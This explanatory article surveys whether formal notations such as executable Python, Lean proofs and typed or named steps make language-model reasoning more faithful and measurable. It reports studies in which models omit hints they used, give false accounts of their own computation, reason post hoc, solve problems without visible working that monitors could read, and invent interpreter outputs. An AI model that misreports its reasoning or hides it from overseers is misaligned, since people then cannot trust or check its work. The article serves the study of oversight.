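# Programming languages for AI reasoning: whether domain-specific languages make a model's reasoning more transparent and measurable

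## What it means for a language to make reasoning transparent or measurable

A large language model, a computer program that answers questions by producing text, usually writes out some working before its answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a juggler who has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. To count the blue golf balls, a model could write that there are 16 / 2 = 8 golf balls and 8 / 2 = 4 blue ones, so the answer is 4. Earlier models wrote such steps only if the user supplied worked examples or added a phrase like "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write them without prompting.

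Most chains of thought are in free prose. People can read prose easily, but an ordinary program can check very little of it, and the text alone does not show whether the written steps led to the answer. Several research groups have therefore proposed that models reason in a stricter notation: code that a computer can run, a proof it can check, or a list of steps with fixed names. Supporters hope this will make the reasoning more transparent and easier to measure. However, "transparent" covers several properties, and a notation can provide one without improving the others.

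### How a chain of thought comes about, and how it misleads

A model writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. It takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one and adds it to the text. It repeats this process to produce both the chain of thought and the answer. Once the model has written "8 golf balls", the 8 is part of the input for every later word, so the model can build on it. But later words don't have to depend on earlier ones, and each word reveals little of the computation that produced it.

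Some written steps are mistaken even when the answer is right. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (Leng, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a model has to apply a list of rules to a patient's record. The model tests the first rule against the wrong measurement, skips the second, never checks the units for the third, and still reaches the correct result. Anyone who graded only the result would miss these errors, and training that rewards correct results would reinforce them.

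A trace, meaning a written record of a model's reasoning in any notation, can also leave things out. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Exame also reports a later finding by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them.

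Models can sometimes solve a problem without writing any steps for a reader to check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

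The third possibility is that the model settles on an answer first and writes the reasoning afterwards. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained a simple classifier to predict the final answers of five small models from their internal activity just before the first word of reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.9 for most pairings of model and task. It scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where writing out the steps helped the models most. The extent to which the reasoning is post hoc therefore seems to depend on whether the model needs it to reach the answer. The researchers then altered the internal activity to steer the models towards wrong answers. In one case, the model gave the wrong answer and supported it with the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball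 player.

### Some terms from computing

A programming language is a notation with fixed rules for writing instructions that a computer can carry out. Python appears most often in this field. A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a formal language for one kind of task, with a limited vocabulary and fixed rules for combining its terms. Spreadsheet formulas are a familiar example.

An interpreter is a program that runs code. A solver is a program that takes a set of logical formulas and determines whether they can all be true together, or which values make them true. Neither contains a language model, and both give the same output for the same input. A type is a label for a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a sum in dollars. Types limit the operations allowed on a value, so before the code runs, a type checker can reject an attempt to add dollars to text.

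Formalization means turning a question in ordinary language into code, logic or a proof language. The proof language in most of the work here is Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before.

### Three senses of "transparent"

The most modest sense of transparency is legibility, which means that a reader can follow the reasoning trace, whatever its quality. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) count a confused or mistaken trace as legible as long as a person can follow it.

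Once a formal notation is involved, it matters whether the formal text means the same as the original. Lean can't verify this because it checks only the proof, not the English. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) therefore treats a valid proof and an accurate translation as independent properties. For *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) planted errors in mathematical steps and had models translate the steps into Lean. Many of the translations could be proved even though the original steps were wrong, a failure the researchers call silent correction. In one case, the model declared x to be a whole number although the step assumed that 3 to the power x equals 5. No whole number satisfies that assumption, so anything can be proved from it. One system in *Beyond Compilation* (2026) produced Lean statements that were well formed 87.2% of the time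 but kept the original meaning only 57.7% of the time. Human reviewers attributed most of that gap to real translation errors.

Faithfulness is the most demanding sense: whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. (Papers on Lean often use the same word for translation accuracy, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

An addition problem shows how the three can differ. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. That account is legible, and written as code it would be an accurate translation of the question because it adds the two given numbers, but it is a false record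 of what happened inside the model.

A trace can also be faithful without being correct or legible. If a model misreads a question and works through its misreading step by step, the trace can faithfully record its reasoning about the wrong problem. A trace may also contain every step of the reasoning but be illegible to a reader who does not know the language.

Testing whether a model's reasoning is faithful requires altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Checking that the steps are correct and lead to the answer is not enough. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) explains that a model that skipped straight to the answer could write the same correct steps as one that needed them.

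### What counts as measurable

A property of a trace is measurable if a fixed rule can compute it from the trace, so that anyone who applies the rule to the same trace gets the same number. Examples include the number of steps and the share of additions in which both quantities have the same unit.

Faithfulness cannot yet be fully measured, because it concerns the model's internals as well as the text, and Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can yet fully read those internals as a process of reasoning. They turn instead to monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines broadly as how well an overseer can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. For a trace, this depends on what a person or program can learn by reading it. Emmons and colleagues had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro grade traces from 0 to 4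 on legibility and on whether they contain all the reasoning a reader would need. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own traces earned over 99% of the available marks on both. To check whether the model was favouring its own work, the researchers repeated the grading with a sister model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got similar results. Such grades are useful, but they rest on a model's judgment, which measurements based on a formal notation might avoid.

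### One problem, four notations

Take a small problem. There are three boxes of 12 pens, and 5 pens are broken. How many good pens are there? In prose, a model might write:

> Three boxes of 12 pens make 36 pens. Five of them are broken, so 36 − 5 = 31 are good.

In Python, the model writes the method and leaves the arithmetic to the interpreter, which prints 31:

```
boxes = 3
pens_per_box = 12
broken = 5
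print(boxes * pens_per_box - broken)
```

Typed steps attach a kind to every quantity. The layout here loosely follows Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, who works through a problem of the same shape about raspberries:

```
v1 = 3 boxes
v2 = 12 pens per box
v3 = 5 pens
t1 = v1 × v2 = 36 pens
t2 = t1 − v3 = 31 pens
Therefore: 31 pens
```

The last version uses the format that Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, devised. It looks like the log of a running program, but no such program exists. The model writes every line, including the results:

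```
Calling count_pens(3, 12)...
...count_pens returned 36
Calling remove_broken(36, 5)...
...remove_broken returned 31
```

A reader can follow all four, given a little patience with the notation. The differences appear when the model makes a mistake.

| Mistake | Prose | Python | Typed steps | Named steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model multiplies 3 by 12 and gets 38 | A reader has to notice | Cannot happen, since the interpreter multiplies | A checker that redoes the arithmetic finds it; the types alone do not | A parser accepts it |
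| The model subtracts 5 pens from 3 boxes, then multiplies by 12 | A reader has to notice | The code runs and prints −24 | The type checker rejects boxes minus pens | A parser accepts it |
| The model takes "5 broken" to mean 5 in each box | A reader has to notice | The code runs and prints 21 | The steps pass, with 21 as the answer | A parser accepts it |

The type checker catches the second mistake only if the types are specific enough. Perrier's raspberry example labels both clusters of fruit and single fruits "count", and with labels that broad, the checker would also accept subtracting pens from boxes.

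Named steps do badly in the table because a parser, a program that splits text into its parts, checks only their form. It can confirm that each opening line has a closing line, that every step name is on the permitted list and that each value is of the right kind. In Cohen and Cohen's tests on 23 varied tasks, 99.3% of the steps were well formed. Researchers can add audits, which are automatic tests for likely reasoning errors. An audit for the pens might confirm that the second step starts with the 36 that the first step produced. Researchers can also give the model a single step on its own to see whether the result depends only on the stated inputs, in which case Cohen and Cohen call the step modular. These checks are weaker, but the format can handle tasks that plain Python cannot. For example, one of Cohen and Cohen's steps names the sport that a given athlete plays.

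No machine catches the third mistake, because each one receives the formal text without the question. This is translation accuracy again, and it limits what the measurements can show. Perrier computes, among other things, the share of steps that pass the type check and whether an unbroken path of valid steps connects the starting numbers to the conclusion. For the correct solution to the pens problem, both steps pass and the path exists. For the version that ends in 21, both steps pass and the path exists. (Even these numbers are not wholly free of a model's judgment, since Perrier's system falls back on GPT-5 to classify lines that its simple patterns cannot sort.)

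None of the four establishes faithfulness either. Perrier concedes that a well-typed trace need not be what drives the model. Python comes closest because the code produces the displayed number, but the code does not reveal why the model wrote that program rather than another.

### Five views

Researchers disagree about which of these properties is worth pursuing and how to pursue it. Their positions differ on who writes the program and what happens to it afterward.

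- The model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, as in program-aided models. The answer comes from the code, so the code explains the answer.
- The model writes a proof, and a checker such as Lean's accepts or rejects it.
- The model writes named steps that a parser can read and an audit can test, and nothing runs. Leng and colleagues call such traces semi-structured.
- People write the program. The model fills in individual steps, and the surrounding code supervises the order and the inputs.
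- Nobody writes one. Overseers set formal languages aside and read the model's prose, or study the network itself.

The last view has considerable support inside AI companies. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reasoning in human language already gives overseers a chance to spot an intention to misbehave. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, so that chance may be shrinking.

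## The view that a program which is run explains its answer

When a model reasons in prose, its answer need not agree with its steps. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) shows a solution to a school arithmetic problem that gives 0 as the answer, although 0 appears nowhere in the reasoning before it.

Running a program closes that gap. The model writes the program, and the answer is whatever an interpreter prints when it runs the code. In the pens problem, anyone can run the code again and get 31, or change 3 boxes to 4 and get 43. Making the same edit in a finished paragraph of prose changes none of the text after it, and if the model rewrites the rest, the new answer again comes from its hidden computation. Supporters conclude that because the program produced the answer, a person who understands the program knows how the answer came about.

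This is a claim about faithfulness. The first people to use the method, though, mostly wanted better arithmetic.

### Leaving the arithmetic to Python

Two groups published almost the same method in late 2022. The groups had observed that a chain of thought requires a model to both plan the solution and do the arithmetic, and that the models of the time were bad at arithmetic. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of doing 50 of them without a mistake.

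Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, call their version program-aided language models. The user gives the model a few worked examples, each a question followed by a short program that solves it. The examples leave out the answers. The user then adds a new question, the model continues the pattern by writing a program for it, and a Python interpreter runs that program to get the answer. The model needs no extra training. In one of the examples, Olivia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each, and the question is how much money she has left. Slightly condensed, the program is:

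```
money_initial = 23
bagels, bagel_cost = 5, 3
money_left = money_initial - bagels * bagel_cost
answer = money_left
```

Gao and colleagues tested the method on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, Codex solved 72.0% with programs and 65.6% with prose. The gap widened when the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex still solved about 61% with programs, but only 20% or 23% with prose (the paper gives both figures). In 16 of the 25 cases the researchers compared, the model's prose was almost identical for the easy and hard versions of the question, which suggests that the errors came from the arithmetic rather than the plan for solving the problem.

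In another test, the researchers had Codex write the same kind of program and then state the result itself, without an interpreter. It solved 23.2% of the GSM8K problems, barely more than the 19.7% it solved with no working at all. So for most of the problems that Codex solved with Python's help, it did not have the answer when it finished writing the program. That is good evidence that it was not doing the post-hoc reasoning that Cox and colleagues found in prose, in which a model works backwards from an answer it already has.

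The evidence is weaker for today's models. GPT-6 Astra may well have the answer to a school mathematics problem before it writes the first line of code, since it can solve much harder problems without writing anything down.

Chen and colleagues got similar results. Codex scored 71.6% on GSM8K with programs and 63.1% with prose. On FinQA, a set of financial questions that often involve numbers in the millions, it scored 64.5% with programs and 40.4% with prose. Both gaps were smaller with GPT-4, which scored 97.2% with programs and 92.0% with prose on GSM8K, and 74.0% and 58.2% on FinQA.

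They also went through 198 questions that the method got wrong on another financial benchmark. In 47% of them the program used the wrong values from the text, in 33% it combined the right values wrongly, and in 15% it did both. In the remaining 5%, the researchers thought the answer was right after all. The mistakes were all in the programs the model wrote, not in Python's arithmetic.

A model that writes a program can still do some of its reasoning in prose. One place it can do so is in comments, which are notes in the program that the interpreter skips. In Python, they start with the symbol #. When Chen and colleagues gave a model no worked examples, it sometimes reasoned in comments instead of code, so they lowered the probability of the # symbol. On one multiple-choice test, the program's output was sometimes only a step towards the answer. In a problem about two trains, the program returned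 2.05, the number of hours after 11 AM when they would meet, and the model then had to work out the clock time in prose.

The interpreter also doesn't check whether a variable's name matches what it holds. Python would do the same subtraction if `money_left` held the number of bagels. Meaningful names do help a reader, and they help the model write the right program. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with a, b and c, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2%.

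In a counting task from Gao and colleagues, the interpreter may do little of the reasoning. The question lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges, and asks how many vegetables there are. The example program lists the vegetables with their quantities and adds them to get 7. A model that follows this pattern has to decide what counts as a vegetable, and Python only does the adding. Codex scored 96.7% on such questions with programs and 73.0% with prose, but the example program gives no reason for leaving out the chair, tables and fridges.

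### Where Faithful Chain-of-Thought stops

Lyu and colleagues claimed that this way of getting sums right also explains the answer. Their method has two stages. In the translation stage, a model turns the question into a chain of English comments and code. The comments break the question into smaller ones, note which of these depend on which, and cite the words in the question that support each step. In the problem-solving stage, an ordinary program runs the code and returns the answer.

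The formal language depends on the task. Arithmetic problems use Python, and some questions that combine several facts use Datalog, a language for stating facts and rules from which an interpreter derives further facts. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes the densities of pears and water, and the Datalog interpreter compares them. For a kitchen robot, the model states a goal in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and a planner works out the actions, such as finding a spilled coke, picking it up and putting it in the trash. For questions about family relationships, a solver applies a small set of rules. If the model writes that Vincent is Dorothy's son and Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter, the solver concludes that Vincent is Gabrielle's grandson.

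The researchers compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought on ten benchmarks, again with Codex:

| Benchmark | Type of question | Prose, % correct | Faithful Chain-of-Thought, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| SVAMP | School arithmetic | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| MultiArith | School arithmetic | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| ASDiv | School arithmetic | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice algebra | 42.1 | 47.2 |
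| SayCan | Plans for a kitchen robot | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions that combine facts | 72.5 | 63.0 |
| Date Understanding | Working out a date | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Sports Understanding | Whether a sports statement is plausible | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| CLUTRR | Family relationships | 48.5 | 58.9 |

The method wins on nine of the ten, although a few of the margins are too small to mean much. It loses clearly on StrategyQA. When the researchers looked at questions there that only the prose method got right, 29% of the errors involved faulty Datalog syntax, and they suspect that Codex had seen little Datalog in training. Many StrategyQA questions are also hard because they require obscure facts, which a solver cannot supply. (OpenAI withdrew this version of Codex in March 2023, so most other teams cannot repeat the experiments.)

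As in the PAL tests, accuracy depended heavily on the solver. Without it, the model had to work out the answer itself, and accuracy fell by 50.8 percentage points on GSM8K, 22.9 on dates and 19.4 on family relationships. Accuracy on the robot plans rose by 2.9 points, perhaps because the written chain already lists the actions almost one for one.

Despite the method's name, the paper limits its guarantee to the problem-solving stage. It calls the translation stage "still opaque", because nobody can see how the model gets from the question to the code.

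A faithful chain can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered that it was, but its chain included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India. Crowd workers checked chains that led to correct answers and judged at least 87% of them fully correct on every type of task except StrategyQA, where the figure was 66.7%. StrategyQA questions have only two possible answers, so a faulty chain often reaches the right one by chance.

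A less obvious gap is that the guarantee covers only the code in the chain, not the English comments. A reader who can't program will rely on the comments, but in the main experiments nothing ensured that they matched the code. When the researchers removed them, accuracy changed little on three of the four benchmarks they tried, but it dropped sharply on the one about family relationships.

### Handing the whole problem to a solver

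A Python program lays out the steps of a solution in order. That suits arithmetic but is awkward for logic puzzles, where people try out assumptions, split the problem into cases and rule things out. *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) therefore has the model describe the problem and a separate solver work out the solution. Suppose there are five books on a shelf and the blue one is to the right of the yellow one. The model writes that each book has a position from 1 to 5 and that `blue_book > yellow_book`. The solver then searches for positions that satisfy every condition. Finally, either a fixed rule or a language model turns the solver's output into an answer.

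The system has four solvers: one for chains of if-then rules, one for first-order logic (which can express "every" and "some"), one for puzzles with a limited set of possible values, and Microsoft's Z3, which handles puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

Unlike a Python solution, the trace contains the premises and the conclusion but not the steps between them, because those happen inside the solver. A reader who wants to know how the conclusion follows has to study the solver's algorithm, which, unlike the inside of a language model, is a published procedure that people understand.

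Pan and colleagues say that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition combines two things that Lyu and colleagues separate, whether the formula correctly translates the question and whether it explains the answer. In one of the errors that Pan and colleagues describe, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote `Dan > Eve`. Whatever the solver concluded still followed from that formula and was explained by it, but it answered a different puzzle.

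With GPT-4, Logic-LM scored higher than prose on four of five benchmarks, including puzzles about the order of objects (87.6% against 75.3%) and the LSAT questions (43.0% against 35.1%). The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of artificial problems that require a straight chain of deductions, where prose scored 98.8% and Logic-LM 83.2%. On another set of deductive problems, Logic-LM's lead grew from 7.1% on questions that required no inference to 39.4% on the deepest, which took up to five steps.

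These scores include answers that did not come from the solvers. If a formula had a grammatical error and would not run, Logic-LM fell back on an ordinary chain of thought. On the LSAT questions, only 32.6% of GPT-4's formulas ran, so about two thirds of the answers there came from a chain of thought, and a user who saw only the answers could not tell which.

Pan and colleagues also let the model revise its faulty formulas using the solver's error messages. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, this raised GPT-4's share of executable formulas from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those formulas fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%. An error message can show that a formula is badly formed, but not that it misrepresents the question.

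### Models that run code as they reason

In all these methods, the model finishes its program before the interpreter starts. A tool-using model alternates with the interpreter instead. It writes prose and then code or some other command. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the text, which becomes the model's next input. This continues until the model gives a final answer.

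*ReAct* (2022), whose name combines "reason" and "act", describes an early version in which the model could consult Wikipedia. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) explains the three parts of each round. A thought is text that the model adds to its own input, with no effect outside the text. An action is a command, such as a search for a topic. An observation is whatever the command returns. On a question-answering benchmark and a fact-checking benchmark, ReAct did better than models that acted without writing thoughts and about as well as a plain chain of thought. A combination of ReAct and chain of thought did best.

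The manufacturing paper also says that the visible thoughts make the mechanism behind the answer transparent, but there is reason to doubt this. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ReAct's success on tasks such as AlfWorld, a simulation of household chores, came from how closely the worked examples resembled the new task, not from mixing thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. If that content matters so little to how well the model does, the thoughts are probably a poor guide to why it acts as it does.

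*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) replaces the fixed commands with Python, so one action can contain a loop, store a result for later or call existing software. This raised success rates by up to 20 percentage points and reduced the number of actions by up to 30%. It also puts more of the work in code that somebody else can run.

More recent systems apply the same loop to hard mathematics. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes it in notation. In round t, the model takes the question x and everything written so far, and writes prose y(t) and code c(t). The interpreter runs c(t) and returns an output o(t). The model samples y(t) and c(t) from a probability distribution, so they may differ on another attempt, while o(t) depends on the code. When researchers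 train a model on records like these, they train it to produce the prose and the code but not the outputs, which come from the interpreter. The software therefore already tracks which text came from the model and which from the interpreter. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues also found that stronger models more often check intermediate results, abandon failed attempts and work backwards from the goal.

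The interpreter often keeps its state between rounds. In the system that Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, variables persist from one piece of code to the next. The model doesn't have to repeat earlier code, but anyone who wants to reproduce round 20 may first have to run the previous 19.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use Python on competition mathematics. They found three patterns in how it used code:

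- Insight to computation: the model reasons in prose until it has reduced the problem to something that a search can settle, and then runs the search.
- Exploration and verification: the model makes a guess and runs short experiments to test it.
- Offloading calculation: the model knows the method and has Python do the laborious part.

Cheng and colleagues had another language model label the purpose of the code in their system's successful solutions. Exploration and discovery were more common than plain calculation, the only one of the three that resembles using a calculator.

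Lin and Xu also prove that a model without a tool has almost no chance of finding some solutions. Suppose a solution requires a function's output, m binary digits long, that nobody can predict without computing it. A model without the tool has to guess, and its chance of being right is 1 in 2^m, or about one in a million for 20 digits. Their result is about what models can do, but it also supports the view that the run explains the answer, because a model whose correct record depends on such a value almost certainly got that value from the run.

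### Sorting a mixed record

A record of this kind interleaves text from the model with text from the interpreter, and running the code again confirms some parts and not others:

| Part of the record | Where it comes from | What running the code again confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Prose between the pieces of code | The model | Nothing |
| Comments and variable names | The model | Nothing |
| Numbers and assumptions typed into the code | The model | How the output depends on them, but not that they are right |
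| Operations in the code | The model chooses them and the interpreter performs them | That they produce the output |
| Returned output | The interpreter | That the output is genuine |
| Final answer | The model | Nothing, unless it repeats the output |

Lin and Xu give a full example of each pattern, and the prose matters much more in some than in others. In their example of insight to computation, a polygon with m sides of one length and n sides of another must be inscribed in a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. The problem is to count the pairs of m and n up to 100 for which this is possible. The model derives the equation m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π in prose, then writes a program that tests whether it has a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs. The program prints 940, which the model gives as its answer.

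The run shows that 940 pairs pass the program's test, but not that the equation describes the polygon or that the test finds every solution. The program compares the sign of a function at two points, so it would miss a curve that crosses zero twice between them.

The exploration example depends far more on its prose. The problem gives two cubic polynomials made from four positive numbers, p, q, r and s. The task is to find the largest λ such that, whatever the four numbers are, at least one of the cubics has a complex root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model works out a symmetric case by hand and gets √3. It runs Python three times to find the roots of other cubics, and finds nothing that contradicts its guess. Then it returns to algebra and arrives at the equation pa²(3 − λ²) + 4qa + 2r = 0. It asserts that every term after the first is positive, and concludes that |b|/|a| is above √3 for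 any root that is not a real number.

Lin and Xu describe this stage as the construction of a rigorous proof, but the assertion is false, because in the model's own symmetric case a is −1/2, which makes 4qa negative. The conclusion is also false. The cubic z³ + 3z² + 3.01z + 1.01 has the permitted form, and at its root −1 + 0.1i the ratio is only 0.1. The answer, √3, is still correct, but a valid proof has to compare the two cubics, which the model never does. Python returned accurate roots every time, but no run produced √3, and the model tried to establish it in prose, using faulty algebra.

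In the offloading example, the model works out the coordinates of one corner of a triangle by hand and writes them into the program. The coordinates are correct, but Python would have run the same calculation on incorrect ones.

Cheng and colleagues give an example of a program with wrong assumptions written into it. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was counting arrangements, taking symmetry into account, and its prose derivation led to 2420/32, or 75.625, which is impossible because a count can't be a fraction. The model then ran code based on the same assumptions, which rounded down to a whole number and returned 75. The correct answer is 88. Running the code replaced an obviously impossible result with a plausible one, which made the error harder for a reader to notice.

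A model sometimes invents the interpreter's part of the record. Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on records with tool use, then gave it problems without a tool. It still wrote code, made up the outputs and treated them as evidence. In one case it continued until it reached its limit of 81,920 tokens (words and fragments of words) without giving an answer. A made-up output can look exactly like a real one in the record, so proof that the code ran has to come from the log of the software that runs it.

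### What execution guarantees

If a model writes a program P and the system takes its answer directly from the interpreter, execution guarantees only that the answer is P's output and that, if the model had written a different program Q, the answer would have been Q's output. Gao and colleagues promise an accurate answer only if the program is correct, and the run doesn't show whether it is correct or why the model wrote P rather than Q.

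The guarantee holds only if the interpreter ran the program and the answer is a copy of its output. In PAL and Faithful Chain-of-Thought, the surrounding software ensures both. In a tool-using model, the software runs the code, but the model writes the final answer itself and can do so without using the code's output.

Training can make a model do more of its reasoning in code. Lin and Xu rewarded their model for using Python earlier in its solutions. Its first code then appeared about 1,000 tokens into a solution instead of about 4,000, and it ran code an average of 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3. Its accuracy on a competition test didn't change significantly. Giving a model an interpreter doesn't ensure that the model will use it. When Cheng and colleagues gave one to the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the model hardly used it on a set of hard competition problems, and its score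 fell from 66.0% to 58.0%.

More code does not necessarily mean more explanation, however. For the pens problem, a model could write a program with a single line:

```
print(31)
```

The interpreter runs the line and returns 31, so the program did cause the answer, as guaranteed. But the program doesn't explain the answer, because whatever reasoning led to 31 took place before the model wrote the line.

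Changing the number of boxes to 4, both in the question and wherever the program uses it, catches this case. The original program then prints 43, while the one-line program doesn't use the number of boxes and still prints 31. The test doesn't catch a program that uses its inputs in the wrong way. The program that counts 5 broken pens in each box passes because its output changes from 21 to 28.

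## The view that reasoning should be written as a proof a machine can check

Some researchers want models to write their reasoning as a proof, or something close to one, because a proof checker can reject the whole trace if one step is bad. An interpreter, by contrast, runs any program that follows the rules of the language, including the one-line pens program and the one that misreads the question.

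### Propositions as types, proofs as programs

Lean and similar proof checkers are based on the Curry–Howard correspondence, in which a proposition corresponds to a type and a proof of the proposition is a program of that type. For example, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair that contains a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

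Take the claim that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. In Lean, it looks like this:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states the claim, with ∧ for "and". The second line is the proof, a function that takes a pair h and returns its second part followed by its first. Lean checks that the function's type matches the claim and accepts the proof. If the second line were `fun h => ⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the returned pair would start with a proof of P where the claim requires a proof of Q, and Lean would reject it. Lean does this without running the function, and the check covers every P and Q, whereas a run tests one input.

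When Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and any definitions and assumptions the file adds. Lean does not check whether the statement matches the question someone meant to ask.

### Typed Chain-of-Thought

Perrier applies a much weaker form of the correspondence to school arithmetic. The system prompts GPT-5 for a short program that lists premises, operations and an answer, then prints the program as typed steps like those in the pens example. Every value has a numeric type, such as whole number or fraction, and a unit, such as a count or US dollars. Addition requires matching units. Multiplying by a dollar amount gives dollars, but the rules forbid dividing by one, so a program can't use the obvious division to find how many 3-dollar bagels 15 dollars will buy.

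The software then builds a graph with one kind of node for values and another for operations. Arrows run from each value to the operation that uses it, and from the operation to its result. For the pens, they lead from 3 and 12 through a multiplication to 36, then from 36 and 5 through a subtraction to 31. If a model wrote only "Therefore: 31 pens", no arrow would connect the premises to the answer. The graph therefore shows the flaw in the one-line program without a second run on a changed question.

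Perrier computes several numbers from the graph. For a trace with N steps, of which M are operations with units to check, the main ones are:

```
Coverage               = typed steps included in the graph / N
Evidence validity rate = steps whose preconditions hold / N
Unit validity ratio    = operations with consistent units / M
Path existence         = 1 if typed steps link premises to answer, else 0
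```

The preconditions are modest. For a multiplication, they require two numbers to multiply. The general acceptance rule is:

```
Accept if Coverage ≥ α, Evidence validity rate ≥ β and Path existence = 1
```

The paper sets α to 0.50 and β to 0.60, but its results come from two other rules, called gates. The relaxed gate requires a path and an evidence validity rate of at least 0.30. The strict gate raises that minimum to 0.80 and also requires a unit validity ratio of at least 0.80 and consistent numbers. Under the strict gate, any solution with fewer than five operations fails if it has a single unit error.

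In one of the paper's examples, Joseph spent $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the question is how much he spent in total. The program correctly computes 500 − 60 = 440 and 500 + 440 = 940, but labels the 60 as a count instead of dollars. The unit validity ratio is therefore 1/2, and the strict gate rejects the solution. The only error in the reasoning is the label, though Perrier presents the rejection as the gate catching invalid reasoning. The example also gives the trace full coverage and an unbroken path, although the paper's rules exclude from the graph any step that fails its type check.

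A deeper difference from Lean is that the types in Typed Chain-of-Thought do not contain the whole claim. In Lean, a proof that 3 × 12 − 5 = 31 has that equation as its type, and nobody can write a proof that the result is 32. In Typed Chain-of-Thought, the type of the answer is only a number with a unit, so 32 pens has the same type as 31 pens. Taken strictly, a program of that type proves only that such a number exists. The type check can catch a confusion of units, but it does not prove that the answer is correct.

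### What the 199 problems show

Perrier tested the system on 199 questions from GSM8K. For each question, the system sampled several programs, discarded those that failed the gate and took the most common answer among the rest. If none passed, it gave no answer. It got 69.8% of the questions right with the relaxed gate and 54.3% with the strict one. GPT-5 got 19.6% when it gave only an answer.

The 50-point gain is little evidence that types help, because the baseline included no working. Much of the gain could come from writing out the steps, whether or not anything checks them. In Gao and colleagues' tests, writing the steps in prose more than tripled Codex's score on the same benchmark. The natural comparisons are with ordinary prose and program-aided models. Perrier's notebook has a place for both, but the paper reports results for neither. GPT-5's score of 69.8% is also poor, given that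 GPT-4 had already scored 92.0% with prose in Chen and colleagues' tests. Truncated outputs, which the paper describes as common, may have lowered GPT-5's score.

The comparison between accepted and rejected runs is more informative, because the same model wrote both in the same format:

| Gate | Accepted runs that were correct | Rejected runs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 511 of 586 (87.2%) | 251 of 614 (40.9%) |
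| Strict | 471 of 514 (91.6%) | 291 of 686 (42.4%) |

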